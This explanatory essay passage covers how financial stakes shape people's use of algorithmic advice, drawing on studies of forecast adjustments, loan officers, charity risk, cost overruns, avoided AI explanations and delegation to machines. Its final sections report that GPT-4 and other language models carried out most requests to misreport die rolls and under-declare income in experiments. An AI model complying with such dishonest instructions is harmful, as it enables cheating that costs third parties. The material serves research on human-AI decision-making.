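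The pattern has held up in more data. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. Statistically correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them. Without random assignment, even this many forecasts cannot show why the planners leaned upwards.

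### Doubt that comes from prior belief

There is also a legitimate reason to check unwelcome advice more closely, since it may be more likely to be wrong. The earlier example assumed that favourable and unfavourable recommendations were wrong equally often. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of the sites the manager proposes would make good shops, and that the system judges both good and bad sites correctly 75 per cent of the time.

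Suppose that, out of 100 sites, the system approves 60 good ones and 5 bad ones, and rejects 20 good ones and 15 bad ones. Then 5 of its 65 approvals are wrong, or about 8 per cent, compared with 20 of its 35 rejections, or 57 per cent. A decision maker who has time to check only some of the recommendations should check the rejections. The same reasoning applies to Ditto and Lopez's saliva test, since a healthy student has good reason to doubt a paper strip test that indicates she has a deficiency.

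The argument depends on where the 80 per cent figure comes from. If it comes from the record of her past proposals, her extra scrutiny is sensible. If she believes it because she wants to expand, the calculation only makes her wish look like a rational policy. She can also go wrong by dismissing a rejection without investigating it. The fact that a rejection is probably mistaken is a reason to look into it, and she should then decide based on what she finds, even if it supports the rejection.

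People scrutinise arguments more closely when the arguments conflict with their beliefs, even if they have nothing to gain. Edwards and Smith (1996) treat this as widely accepted and try to explain how the closer scrutiny works. They studied arguments, not a machine's recommendations.

Three experiments on public-sector decisions tested whether beliefs affect the use of algorithmic advice in the same way. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias.

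The second experiment confirmed that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's. Dutch civil servants did not show the pattern in the third experiment, which used the same design shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Netherlands. They may have been unusually alert to discrimination at the time.

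The stereotype in these experiments was a prior belief, and participants gained nothing when a teacher did badly. The results therefore show that people can follow advice selectively even when they have no stake in the outcome. A company whose managers follow advice selectively cannot assume that removing their bonuses would stop them.

### Paying people to be right

One way to test whether people sincerely distrust advice is to pay them for accuracy. Zhang and Rand did this in their study of partisans taking advice from other people. In the $10 group, a second rating earned $8 if it was one point away from the fact-checkers' average, $2 if it was two points away, and nothing if it was three or more points away. A Democrat who privately thought a Republican's rating was right, but stayed two points away from it because she hated to agree with him, risked losing $8.

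Higher pay may make people think harder or trust their own first guess less, and either would lead them to follow all advice more. Distaste for the other party would therefore show up only if higher pay raised the use of opponents' advice more than the use of allies' advice. Measured by weight of advice, participants followed advice slightly more when $10 was at stake, so the unchanged gap between Democrats' use of allies' and opponents' advice probably does not mean that they overlooked the money.

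A company could run the same test on its managers by rewarding them for accurate forecasts and measuring how much weight they then give to welcome and unwelcome advice. If managers with an expansion bonus began to give more weight to the advisor's pessimistic forecasts but not to its optimistic ones, they had probably been discounting the pessimistic ones on purpose.

A stake in accuracy can also change how well people use a machine's advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid online workers to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI system's prediction and then answered again. One group received fixed pay. The other could lose part of a bonus with each mistake, 80 cents of a possible $2 on half of the reviews and 10 cents of a possible $1 on the other half. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was wrong about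 half the time, so following it blindly was no better than guessing.

In the first experiment, with 85 participants, workers who stood to lose 80 cents were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong. They resisted wrong advice about as often as the fixed-pay group. Workers who stood to lose only 10 cents resisted wrong advice less often than the fixed-pay group. Haduong and Smith conclude that higher stakes lead people to use AI advice more appropriately.

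The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Final accuracy was 49 per cent with the performance bonus and 48 per cent without it, on a task where guessing gives 50 per cent. The difference in correct switching had an effect size of 0.023, on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means everyone in one group did better than everyone in the other. An effect that small would not normally be statistically significant with 85 people, so the reported p-value of 0.008 is hard to reconcile with it. The researchers also rejected about three-quarters of all submissions because workers failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI to answer the open questions.

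A second experiment, with 76 workers, added explanations that highlighted the words behind each prediction. The advantage of the 80-cent penalty was no longer significant, and workers with 10 cents at stake again resisted wrong advice less than those on fixed pay. The workers may have had no way to tell a fake review from a real one, and some admitted to guessing. This explanation fits Kunda's finding that caring about accuracy does not help people who have no better method.

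Both studies paid people only for being right. The retail manager with an expansion bonus would have two conflicting rewards, and their relative size would matter. If rejecting a shop costs her $5,000 in bonus and an accurate forecast earns her $500, she can knowingly overstate her forecast and still come out ahead. An experiment could hold the expansion bonus fixed and raise the payment for accuracy in steps. If the gap closed, the payment at that point would show how much money it takes to get an honest forecast.

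## How a stake changes estimates of cost and risk

A manager reviewing a sales forecast has one figure to accept or resist, but most business plans contain several: a gain, the chance that something goes wrong, and the size of the loss if it does. Someone with a stake in the outcome may misjudge any of these, or may judge them all correctly and still approve a bad plan.

Suppose a company's planning system assesses a cheap warehouse site on a flood plain. Building there would certainly save 10 million, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a flood that would cause 60 million of damage. On average the plan loses 2 million (10 − 0.2 × 60). The operations director wants the site because her bonus depends on savings. If she persuades herself that the chance of a flood is only 15 per cent, the plan appears to gain 1 million. She could also favour the plan without believing anything false. If half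 the damage would fall on neighbouring farms that the company will not compensate, the plan gains the company 4 million on average, even with a 20 per cent chance of a flood.

| What the director does | Chance of flood she uses | Damage she counts | Value she sees | True value to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts everything accurately | 20% | 60 million | −2 million | −2 million |
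| Shades the risk | 15% | 60 million | +1 million | −2 million |
| Leaves half the damage to others | 20% | 30 million | +4 million | −2 million |
| Does both | 15% | 30 million | +5.5 million | −2 million |

A small change in the estimated risk or cost can change whether this plan is worthwhile. It breaks even at a flood risk of 16.7 per cent, or when the farms bear 10 million of the 60 million.

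A better flood forecast might correct the director's underestimate of the risk, while a law requiring the company to compensate the farmers would address the costs it passes on to them. Paying the director for an accurate flood estimate would show which problem the company has. She would still say 15 per cent if she had deceived herself, but 20 per cent if she knew the risk and was only passing on the costs.

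### Loan officers paid for approvals

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) came close to running this test on professionals, though no machine advised them. The economists recruited 209 loan officers from Indian banks, half with at least ten years' experience, to judge real applications for unsecured small-business loans. A lender had already processed the applications, so the economists knew which of its loans had gone bad. In each session, an officer reviewed six files without knowing the mix: four loans that had performed, one that had gone bad, and one application the lender had rejected.

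A random draw set each officer's pay scheme for each session. The three main schemes paid the following amounts per file, in rupees. A typical officer earned about 125 rupees an hour at their regular job.

| Scheme | Approves, loan performs | Approves, loan defaults | Declines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Approval bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 |

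The officers approved 71 per cent of applications under the baseline and about 8 percentage points more under the approval bonus, and they read about as much of each file under both. An officer who cared only about money would have approved every file unread under the bonus. Cole and colleagues think the officers held back out of concern for their careers and reputations. The scheme with a penalty hardly reduced approvals overall, but it made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later went bad.

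Officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. The ratings did not affect their pay or bind their decisions, and the organisers reminded them that nobody would review the scores. An officer who wanted the bonus could therefore give a weak applicant a low rating and still approve the loan. If ratings rose along with approvals, the bonus had probably affected officers' judgement as well as their decisions.

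According to the paper's introduction, officers with volume incentives inflated their ratings by as much as 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would lift an average applicant above about 62 per cent of the others. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in another version of *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, trace the figure to two schemes other than the approval bonus in the table. These schemes paid 50 or 100 rupees if an approved loan performed and nothing otherwise, so officers on them also had nothing to lose by approving every application.

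The plain approval bonus had a much weaker effect on ratings. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in a third version of *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, report an increase of 0.144 standard deviations, significant only at the 10 per cent level. When they control for which officer rated which file, the increase falls to 0.006, and this estimate is about twice as precise. The bonus therefore seems to have changed officers' actions far more than their opinions of the files.

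The two stronger schemes may have worked differently. An officer who earns 100 rupees only if the borrower repays has a reason to hope the borrower is sound, and that hope can bias the officer's reasoning. An officer who earns 20 rupees whether or not the borrower repays has no such reason. However, the size of the payment alone could also explain the difference, since 100 rupees is five times as much as 20.

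Cole and colleagues offer three explanations for inflated ratings and cannot choose between them. Loan officers may have looked less carefully and so noticed fewer warning signs. They may have disliked approving a loan they had just rated poorly, in case it hurt their reputation. Or they may have been thinking wishfully, because they were uncomfortable believing that the loans they wanted to approve were bad.

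Among the roughly 70 officers who took personality tests, neither optimists nor overconfident officers, who wrongly ranked themselves in the top tenth, responded more strongly to the pay schemes. Optimists gave higher ratings in general, and overconfident officers read less of each file. If this is right, a bank could not keep pay for approvals from misleading its officers by hiring people who are less optimistic or less confident. But the evidence is weak, because 70 officers are few for such a comparison, and the comparison measured how much of each file they read, not how they rated it.

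### What deferred pay did to effort

Regulators often propose that banks pay bonuses later, so that employees think beyond the next few months. Cole and colleagues tested a 90-day delay in sessions where officers had to pay 3 rupees for each additional section of a file. The delay cut measures of effort by 5 to 14 per cent.

Deferring pay had an especially large effect under the scheme with a penalty. Officers paid immediately bought about 1.2 more sections per file than those on the baseline scheme, while officers paid the same amount later bought about 0.5 fewer. Deferral may also have weakened the temptation to approve bad loans. Officers approved about as many loans under a delayed approval bonus as under an immediate one, but the loans approved under the delayed bonus were more profitable. Cole and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

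The experiment tested only the effect of delaying pay, since the economists already knew how each loan had turned out. A real bank defers pay mainly to see whether borrowers repay before it settles the bonus. The benefit of that information could outweigh the loss of effort, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

To make officers bear more of the losses, the economists also gave some of them 200 rupees at the start of a session and deducted any penalties from that money. This resembles making the warehouse company pay for all the flood damage. The change had only small, statistically insignificant effects on effort and approvals. But the most an officer could lose was less than two hours' wages, whereas in her real work she might lose her job over a run of bad loans.

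### A bank that switched to volume pay

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a similar change in pay with real loans at a large American bank. The bank wanted officers to seek out new customers, so in January 2005 it moved about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80 per cent of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on the speed of decisions.

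Officers made 31 per cent more loans, although applications did not increase or improve in quality. The average loan was also 15 per cent larger, so the bank lent roughly half as much again. Officers lent more than the customer had asked for in about 17 per cent of their loans, compared with about 3.5 per cent for officers on a fixed salary. The share of loans that defaulted within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 4.3 per cent, an increase of 28 per cent (the figure in the paper's summary is 24). The bank's risk managers noticed the defaults and recommended ending the programme, and in early 2006 the bank went back to fixed salaries.

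The officers collected a bonus when they made a loan, and the bank bore the loss if the borrower defaulted, much as the director leaves the farms to bear the damage. They could therefore have approved weaker loans even if they judged the risk accurately.

The officers' own ratings offer some evidence about what they believed. If the bonus had made borrowers look safer to them, their average ratings should have improved, but those averages did not change. But when officers on volume pay decided whether to approve a loan, their own rating mattered about two-thirds less than it did for officers on a fixed salary, while scores from an outside credit agency mattered nearly twice as much. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers approved applicants whose paperwork looked good and ignored unfavourable impressions from interviews and other contact.

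This looks more like a change in choice than in belief, but the ratings are an imperfect record of belief. Unlike the Indian ratings, these helped determine loan terms, so officers had reasons to give ratings that differed from their private opinions. The ratings of officers on volume pay also stopped predicting which borrowers would default. These officers may have put less thought into their ratings, since their bonus rewarded speed and they reached decisions about three days sooner, in a process that usually took about 40 days.

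The study also lacked random assignment, because the bank grouped officers by which of two old personnel systems held their records. Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the groups in the year before the change, so the comparison is fairly persuasive. But the bank changed the officers' duties along with their pay, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the bonus.

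### The same risk, weighed differently

The director might also believe the risk is 20 per cent, know who would bear the damage, and still give the risk less weight because the plan benefits her. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, isolated this effect in a laboratory experiment without automated advice. She told participants the exact odds, so they did not have to estimate them and could not skew an estimate in their own favour.

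Exley recruited 100 Stanford students and first found out how much each valued money for the American Red Cross. A student might, for example, be indifferent between $10 for herself and $20 for the charity. Exley then offered lotteries in which the student or the charity would receive either that amount or nothing, and measured how much the risk lowered the value students placed on them. In some choices, all the money went to the same side, so students had no use for an excuse not to give. In others, they chose between money for themselves and money for the charity.

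| Risk in the lottery | Fall in value when no conflict exists | Fall in value when self and charity compete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% chance that the charity gets nothing | 8% | 32% |
| 50% chance that the charity gets nothing | about 50% | about 60% |
| 50% chance that the student gets nothing | about 50% | about 40% |

When students did not have to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they treated the charity's risk and their own almost identically. When they did have to choose, they became more cautious about the charity's risk and less cautious about their own. The student in the example, who valued a certain $20 for the charity as highly as $10 for herself, would value a 95 per cent chance of that $20 only as highly as $6.80 for herself.

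Students who kept more money when nothing was at risk were also more likely to use risk as an excuse. The decisions were anonymous, so a wish to impress others probably does not explain them. Exley found the same pattern when the recipient was another participant instead of a charity.

This complicates the test that asks the director for a probability. Every student could have stated the odds correctly, so paying them for accuracy would have revealed nothing. They may have sincerely felt that a gift with a 5 per cent chance of failure was hardly worth making, though an observer might conclude that they were knowingly selfish. The students played for small sums, and nobody has shown that a director would weigh the risk of a flood in the same way.

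### Optimism and misrepresentation in large projects

Planners of railways, bridges and public buildings often underestimate costs by a wide margin, and researchers disagree about how many of them believe their own estimates. The innocent explanation is the planning fallacy, a term Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 for the tendency to predict how a project will go from the details of its plan while neglecting how similar projects have gone.

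Kahneman described how he and some colleagues underestimated the time they needed to write a school textbook on judgement. Although they had nobody to deceive, each estimated that they would finish in about two years. One of them, an expert on such projects, then recalled that many comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. His own estimate had been as hopeful as the rest, even though he already knew this history. The team carried on and took eight years.

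In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. They argued that honest forecasters would err in both directions and improve with experience, but estimates had not improved in 70 years. They concluded that planners understated costs to get their projects approved, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation.

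Even honest forecasters can produce overruns in almost every project that goes ahead, as Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013). Suppose that every proposed bridge will really cost 100 million, and that honest engineers estimate 80 million for half of them and 120 million for the other half. If a government builds only the bridges with estimates below 100 million, every bridge it builds will overrun by 25 per cent, even though the average estimate across all the proposals was exactly right. Selecting projects this way has the same effect as running a forecast several times and keeping the most favourable result, but it can happen without anyone intending it.

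Other critics object to measuring overruns from the estimate made at the decision to build. A railway may gain stations and tunnels between that decision and its opening, so part of the overrun pays for a bigger railway. The lack of improvement in estimates is also weak evidence of lying, because a planner may wait ten years to learn what a project cost, and people can ignore past failures they know about, as the textbook team did.

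Flyvbjerg came to see optimism and misrepresentation as complementary explanations, with misrepresentation more important where political pressure is strong. In the warehouse plan, an optimist who believes the figure is 15 per cent and a strategic planner who believes it is 20 both write 15, so their documents are identical.

### Where the effects could enter a machine's plan

Studies with real software have tested only parts of this process. Loan officers changed the entries in a bank's rating system to get approvals, and planners raised computer forecasts too far, but nobody had randomly assigned their stakes. The officers in New England came to rely more on formula-based outside credit scores after the bank began paying them for volume. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people a stake in the outcome and then measured how they interpret the risks and costs in a machine's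 plan. The claims that follow are therefore predictions.

The planning system might give the chance of a flood as a range from 10 to 30 per cent. The warehouse is worth 4 million if the chance is 10 per cent and minus 8 million if it is 30 per cent. A director who wants the site can quote the lower figure as "within the system's own estimate", while one who dislikes it can quote the higher. In later laboratory work on donations, people used unknown odds as an excuse about as much as known ones, so a range may give a director as good an excuse as a single figure.

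The director can mislead more precisely by quoting an estimate that depends on an assumption. Suppose the system estimates a 15 per cent chance of a flood if the council finishes its new river barrier on time and 40 per cent if the barrier is late, and it gives a 20 per cent probability of delay. The overall risk is then 20 per cent (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40). If the director's summary says "15 per cent, assuming the barrier is on schedule", it quotes the system correctly but makes a loss of 2 million look like a gain of 1 million. She may not notice that she has left out the risk if the barrier is late.

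Some assumptions are harder to see. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a statistical model to the bank's 2004 loans and used it to predict defaults in 2005. The predictions worked for officers on a fixed salary but failed for those on volume pay, especially where they had lent more than the customer requested, because the model had been fitted to loans of ordinary size. Similarly, the director could accept the system's flood estimate and then double the stock she keeps in the warehouse. The 20 per cent chance of a flood would still be correct, but the estimated loss of 60 million would be far too low.

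Decision makers can weigh statements of confidence in the uneven way that Exley measured. Suppose the system reports 95 per cent confidence both that the warehouse will deliver its savings and that a flood wall would protect the farms. The director may repeat both figures accurately but treat the first as near certainty and object to the wall because "even the model can't guarantee that it will work".

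Omitted costs could matter most, because the system can leave them out before the director reads the plan. If the company has set up the system to count only the company's own losses, it will report that the warehouse is worth 4 million. That figure is correct for the company, but the plan doesn't mention the 30 million of possible damage to the farms. The director then has no risk to understate or harm to explain away unless she asks what the system left out.

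## Harm to others: what users avoid learning and whom they blame

If the operations director asks the planning system which losses its figures exclude, she learns that a flood could cost the neighbouring farms 30 million, which makes the warehouse harder to defend. If she doesn't ask, she can approve the plan and think no worse of herself. Her ignorance gives her moral wiggle room, which is uncertainty or distance that lets a person act selfishly while still feeling or appearing decent. Economists call it wilful ignorance when someone avoids a question because the answer would make a profitable choice harder to justify.

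### A free button that many people left alone

In a classic experiment that involved no machine, Dana, Weber and Kuang (*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, 2007) asked participants to choose between two ways of sharing money with a stranger. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When choosers could see all the amounts, 14 of 19 chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

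Another group saw only their own payments, still $6 for A and $5 for B. A random draw had determined whether the stranger's payments were the original ones or the reverse, $5 for A and $1 for B. Under the reversed payments, A was better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out, for free, which payments applied. IFLScience reports that about 44 per cent did not click. Among the choosers who faced the original payments, only 6 of 16 took B.

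Someone who cared only about money would take A in both versions, and someone who cared about the stranger would click. The drop from 74 to 38 per cent therefore suggests that some people are generous only when they can't avoid seeing how a selfish choice affects someone else.

These groups were small, but later studies support the finding. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind version that also controlled for other explanations of the behaviour. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled many experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result.

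Some of the people who did not look were probably just indifferent. If those who looked behaved as they would have if the experimenters had told them the facts, the whole fall of 15.6 points came from the 40 per cent who did not look. About four in ten of that group (15.6 ÷ 40) would then have been generous had they known the facts, and the rest would have acted the same either way.

Laziness does not explain well why some participants avoided learning how their choices affected others. People who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to act altruistically than people who received the information automatically. If participants had skipped the information at random, the two groups should have been equally altruistic.

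### Loan officers who skipped the explanation

Many AI systems explain a prediction only on request, so users can choose not to see the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan tested whether a financial stake makes people less willing to request one. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender that was issuing real loans of $10,000. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classified as low risk and the other as high risk.

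Participants were randomly assigned one of two bonuses. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the research, some received a fixed 50 cents and others received $1 if the loan was repaid. The second bonus is closer to a stake in accuracy than the director's is, because it rewarded participants for picking borrowers who would repay. But it also gave them a reason to follow the AI even if its risk scores penalised people for their race or gender.

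Chan preregistered the design as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), with a planned sample of 2,500. Each participant's answers would decide the loans only if a draw selected that participant, and Chan planned to exclude anyone who had not understood this. In the registered design, participants could follow the AI and approve one borrower, or override it and approve both. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of the December 2025 version, instead describes participants dividing a single loan between the two borrowers. The 2026 abstract refers to approving loans, which fits the registration better. On either description, a fair-minded participant might prefer to treat the borrowers equally, which would give the one with the worse score more money than following the AI would.

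The most detailed explanations used a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose a model estimates a borrower's default risk at 10 per cent when it uses neither her employment gap nor her gender. The estimate is 16 per cent with the gap alone, 12 per cent with gender alone and 22 per cent with both. The gap adds 6 points if it is included first (10 to 16) and 10 points if it is included after gender (12 to 22), so SHAP assigns it the average, 8 points. Gender adds 2 points if included first and 6 if included second, for an average of 4. A loan officer who reads this explanation learns that a third of the 12-point increase comes from the borrower being a woman.

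Roughly 80 per cent of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation. Participants whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute puts the difference in avoidance at about 10 percentage points when the experiment drew attention to fairness. Altiorem's figure is 8.8 points, or 19.5 per cent.

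Altiorem's two figures imply that about 45 per cent of participants on fixed pay and about 54 per cent of those paid on repayment avoided the explanation. (The Harvard viewing rate implies 55 per cent avoidance overall, perhaps because it averages over more conditions.) Most of the people who skipped the explanation would therefore have skipped it on fixed pay too, so an employer who finds that half her staff never open the explanations can infer very little about their motives.

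### What happened when race and gender disappeared

Chan's control conditions make wilful ignorance a convincing account of the remaining gap. In one, the borrowers' profiles showed whether a phone number was odd or even instead of race and gender. Participants could still avoid an explanation, but the explanation could no longer reveal discrimination, and the gap between the two pay groups almost vanished.

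The larger bonus is unlikely to explain why participants paid on repayment skipped explanations. They could earn twice as much as the others, but if they had skipped explanations to concentrate on the scores, they should have skipped those involving phone numbers just as often, and they did not.

Chan also varied what participants expected to find by hinting that the AI might use financial factors, hinting that it might use demographics, or giving no hint. The bonus had less effect when the explanation looked purely financial. A loan officer whose bonus depended on repayment apparently didn't much mind learning about a borrower's debts, but was more reluctant to learn that the recommendation she was about to follow depended on the borrower's race.

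When participants saw explanations revealing that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk score, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6 per cent increase, which implies the rate rose from about 18 to about 26 per cent. The increase stayed the same after Chan controlled for participants' predictions of how the borrowers would perform, which they had a financial incentive to get right. Participants therefore seem to have objected to the discrimination rather than concluded that the AI was inaccurate.

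The combined effect on lending is probably small. If the bonus leads 8.8 more people in every hundred to skip the explanation, and an explanation would have changed the decisions of 7.4 per cent of them, the bonus changes fewer than one decision in a hundred in this way. The number could be higher, because the people who avoid an explanation may be the ones it would trouble most. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that the bonus makes loan officers keep to the AI's recommendation after they have read the explanation.

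### Why people undervalue explanations

People also skip explanations that would earn them money and raise no moral question. Chan tested this in a separate experiment, registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (2025) with a planned sample of 1,000. An earlier plan also compared a simple AI model with a complex one, but the later registration kept only the comparison between people with and without a short tutorial.

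Participants earned a bonus for correctly predicting whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had rated the borrower as high risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation of the main reason by stating the most they would pay. If a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid, they bought the explanation at that price. An honest bid was therefore best, because a higher one risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing an explanation worth its price.

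Participants then received a free note about the borrower's two-year employment gap. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant the borrower had lost a job, but this borrower had been on an accredited training course. The note should have made the explanation more valuable, because the rating was probably wrong if the gap was the main reason for it, and the note did not matter if the reason was something else.

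To see the difference in value, suppose that half of all high-risk ratings come from an employment gap and half from low income, and that 40 per cent of borrowers in each group repay. Before reading the note, a participant should predict default, and she will be right 60 per cent of the time. The explanation is worth nothing to her because it cannot improve on that. Now suppose the note tells her that any gap was harmless, and that 80 per cent of borrowers with a harmless gap repay.

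| After the note | Best prediction | Chance of being right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the explanation | Repaid | 60% |
| Explanation names the gap | Repaid | 80% |
| Explanation names low income | Defaulted | 60% |

With the explanation, she is right 70 per cent of the time on average, so she should pay up to 10 cents for it if the bonus is $1.

Chan's participants instead lowered their bids by 25.6 per cent after reading the note. Only those who had received the tutorial, which explained both cases, raised their bids, by 23.7 per cent. Many of the others may have felt that they had already learned what they needed from the note. Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so boredom could explain part of the fall, though not the rise after the tutorial. The tutorial may also have contained hints about the answer Chan was looking for.

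A manager who doesn't open an explanation may be protecting her bonus, or she may not see how the explanation would help her. Teaching her when an explanation is useful should help if she doesn't see its value, but if she is protecting her bonus, it could make the problem worse by showing her more clearly what to avoid.

### Rules, examples and goals

The director can also distance herself from the harm before the system produces anything, by how she instructs it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a die-roll task used in hundreds of studies of cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results. They earned one cent per point reported, so always reporting a six earned 60 cents, while honest reporting earned 35 cents on average.

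In the first study by Köbis and colleagues, 597 participants either reported die rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated what the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
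| Training examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In another study, 801 participants did the same tasks, but those offered a machine could report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the machine, and their honesty under each method was almost the same as in the table. The first study is better evidence that the method caused the difference, because everyone in it had to use the method they were given.

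Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. A participant who writes rules has to write something like "if the die shows a two, report a six", which is plainly an instruction to lie. A participant who turns a dial towards profit never mentions a lie and can leave the machine to work out how to make the money. Participants' uncertainty about what the machine will do is partly a pretence, at least with the training examples, because a separate group of people could mostly predict what a machine would do after learning from each set.

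The dial may exaggerate cheating a little, because it had seven settings and a participant who moved it slightly away from accuracy could count as a partial cheat without having intended much. But Köbis and colleagues reached the same main findings when they used the reported die rolls as their measure, and also when they changed the dial's labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the participants who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, which carelessness would not explain.

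However, vagueness cannot fully explain the drop in honesty, because honesty also fell by 20 points among participants who had to write explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. One possible reason is that a participant writes a dishonest rule once, whereas someone reporting in person has to lie again at every roll.

In the warehouse plan, an explicit rule would be "leave damage to neighbouring farms out of the total", which few directors would want a colleague to find in the settings. The goal "minimise our costs" leads to the same omission but sounds like ordinary good management. Köbis and colleagues cite a ride-sharing algorithm set to maximise profit, which urged drivers to move elsewhere so as to create artificial shortages and raise fares. It could have done so without anyone specifying that tactic.

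The machines in these experiments acted for the participants, whereas an automated advisor only recommends a plan, which the director must still read and approve. Seeing a harmful step in writing may bring back some of the moral discomfort that the vague goal had removed, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

### Machines that carry out dishonest requests

Because chatbots take instructions in ordinary language, as people do, Köbis and colleagues could compare the two directly. They asked 390 participants to write instructions for a machine and for a human agent to report die rolls for them. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share among participants who wrote rules. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people.

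The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions they received. The researchers passed the instructions to 975 human agents, who could earn a bonus for complying, and to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran a tax game in which participants earned money and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

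| Requests for full cheating | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

The tax game is closer to the warehouse plan, because somebody other than the experimenters bears the loss. Participants asked machines to under-report only slightly more than they asked people to. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and people to declare 85.0 per cent.

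Human agents who refuse to cheat are therefore an important safeguard, which may be lost when a machine replaces them. Participants classified about 15 in every 100 instructions in the die-roll task as requests for full cheating. At the rates in the table, about 6 of those 15 would succeed with human agents and about 14 with GPT-4, so cheating would increase even if people were no greedier.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and added more runs of GPT-4. In the die-roll task, Llama complied with 79 per cent of requests for full cheating, and the other models each complied with 98 per cent. Reminders about honesty reduced compliance, but a general statement about fairness and integrity reduced it less than a direct ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A company could add such a ban only for the kinds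 of cheating it had anticipated. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a current system would comply.

Users can also get a dishonest result without giving any improper instruction, by choosing an agent that has cheated before. In another study, participants saw several agents' past reports and picked an agent to report for them. They preferred agents who had cheated, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

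### Advice to be honest and advice to lie

A machine can also suggest the harmful choice. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) examined whether people accept such a suggestion, and whether they accept it more readily from a person or from an AI.

Leib and colleagues first paid 367 people to write advice for participants in a die-roll task. Some writers could earn £3 if a reader reported the roll truthfully, and others if a reader reported a six. The writers were not allowed to mention numbers or reveal that they stood to gain. The researchers then used the writers' texts to train GPT-J, an open-source language model, to write both kinds of advice. After screening all the texts for clarity and grammar, they kept 80, with 20 of each kind from each source.

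New participants each read one piece of advice, rolled a die in private and reported the result for money. Some knew whether a person or an AI had written the advice, and others did not. A comparison group read no advice.

Advice to lie increased dishonesty, but advice to be honest did not increase honesty. This was true of both human and AI advice, whether or not participants were told who had written it. The pattern resembles an acceptance gap, since participants followed the profitable advice and ignored the costly kind. But the comparison is uneven, because advice to lie could change the behavior of participants who would otherwise have told the truth, while advice to be honest could not make them any more honest.

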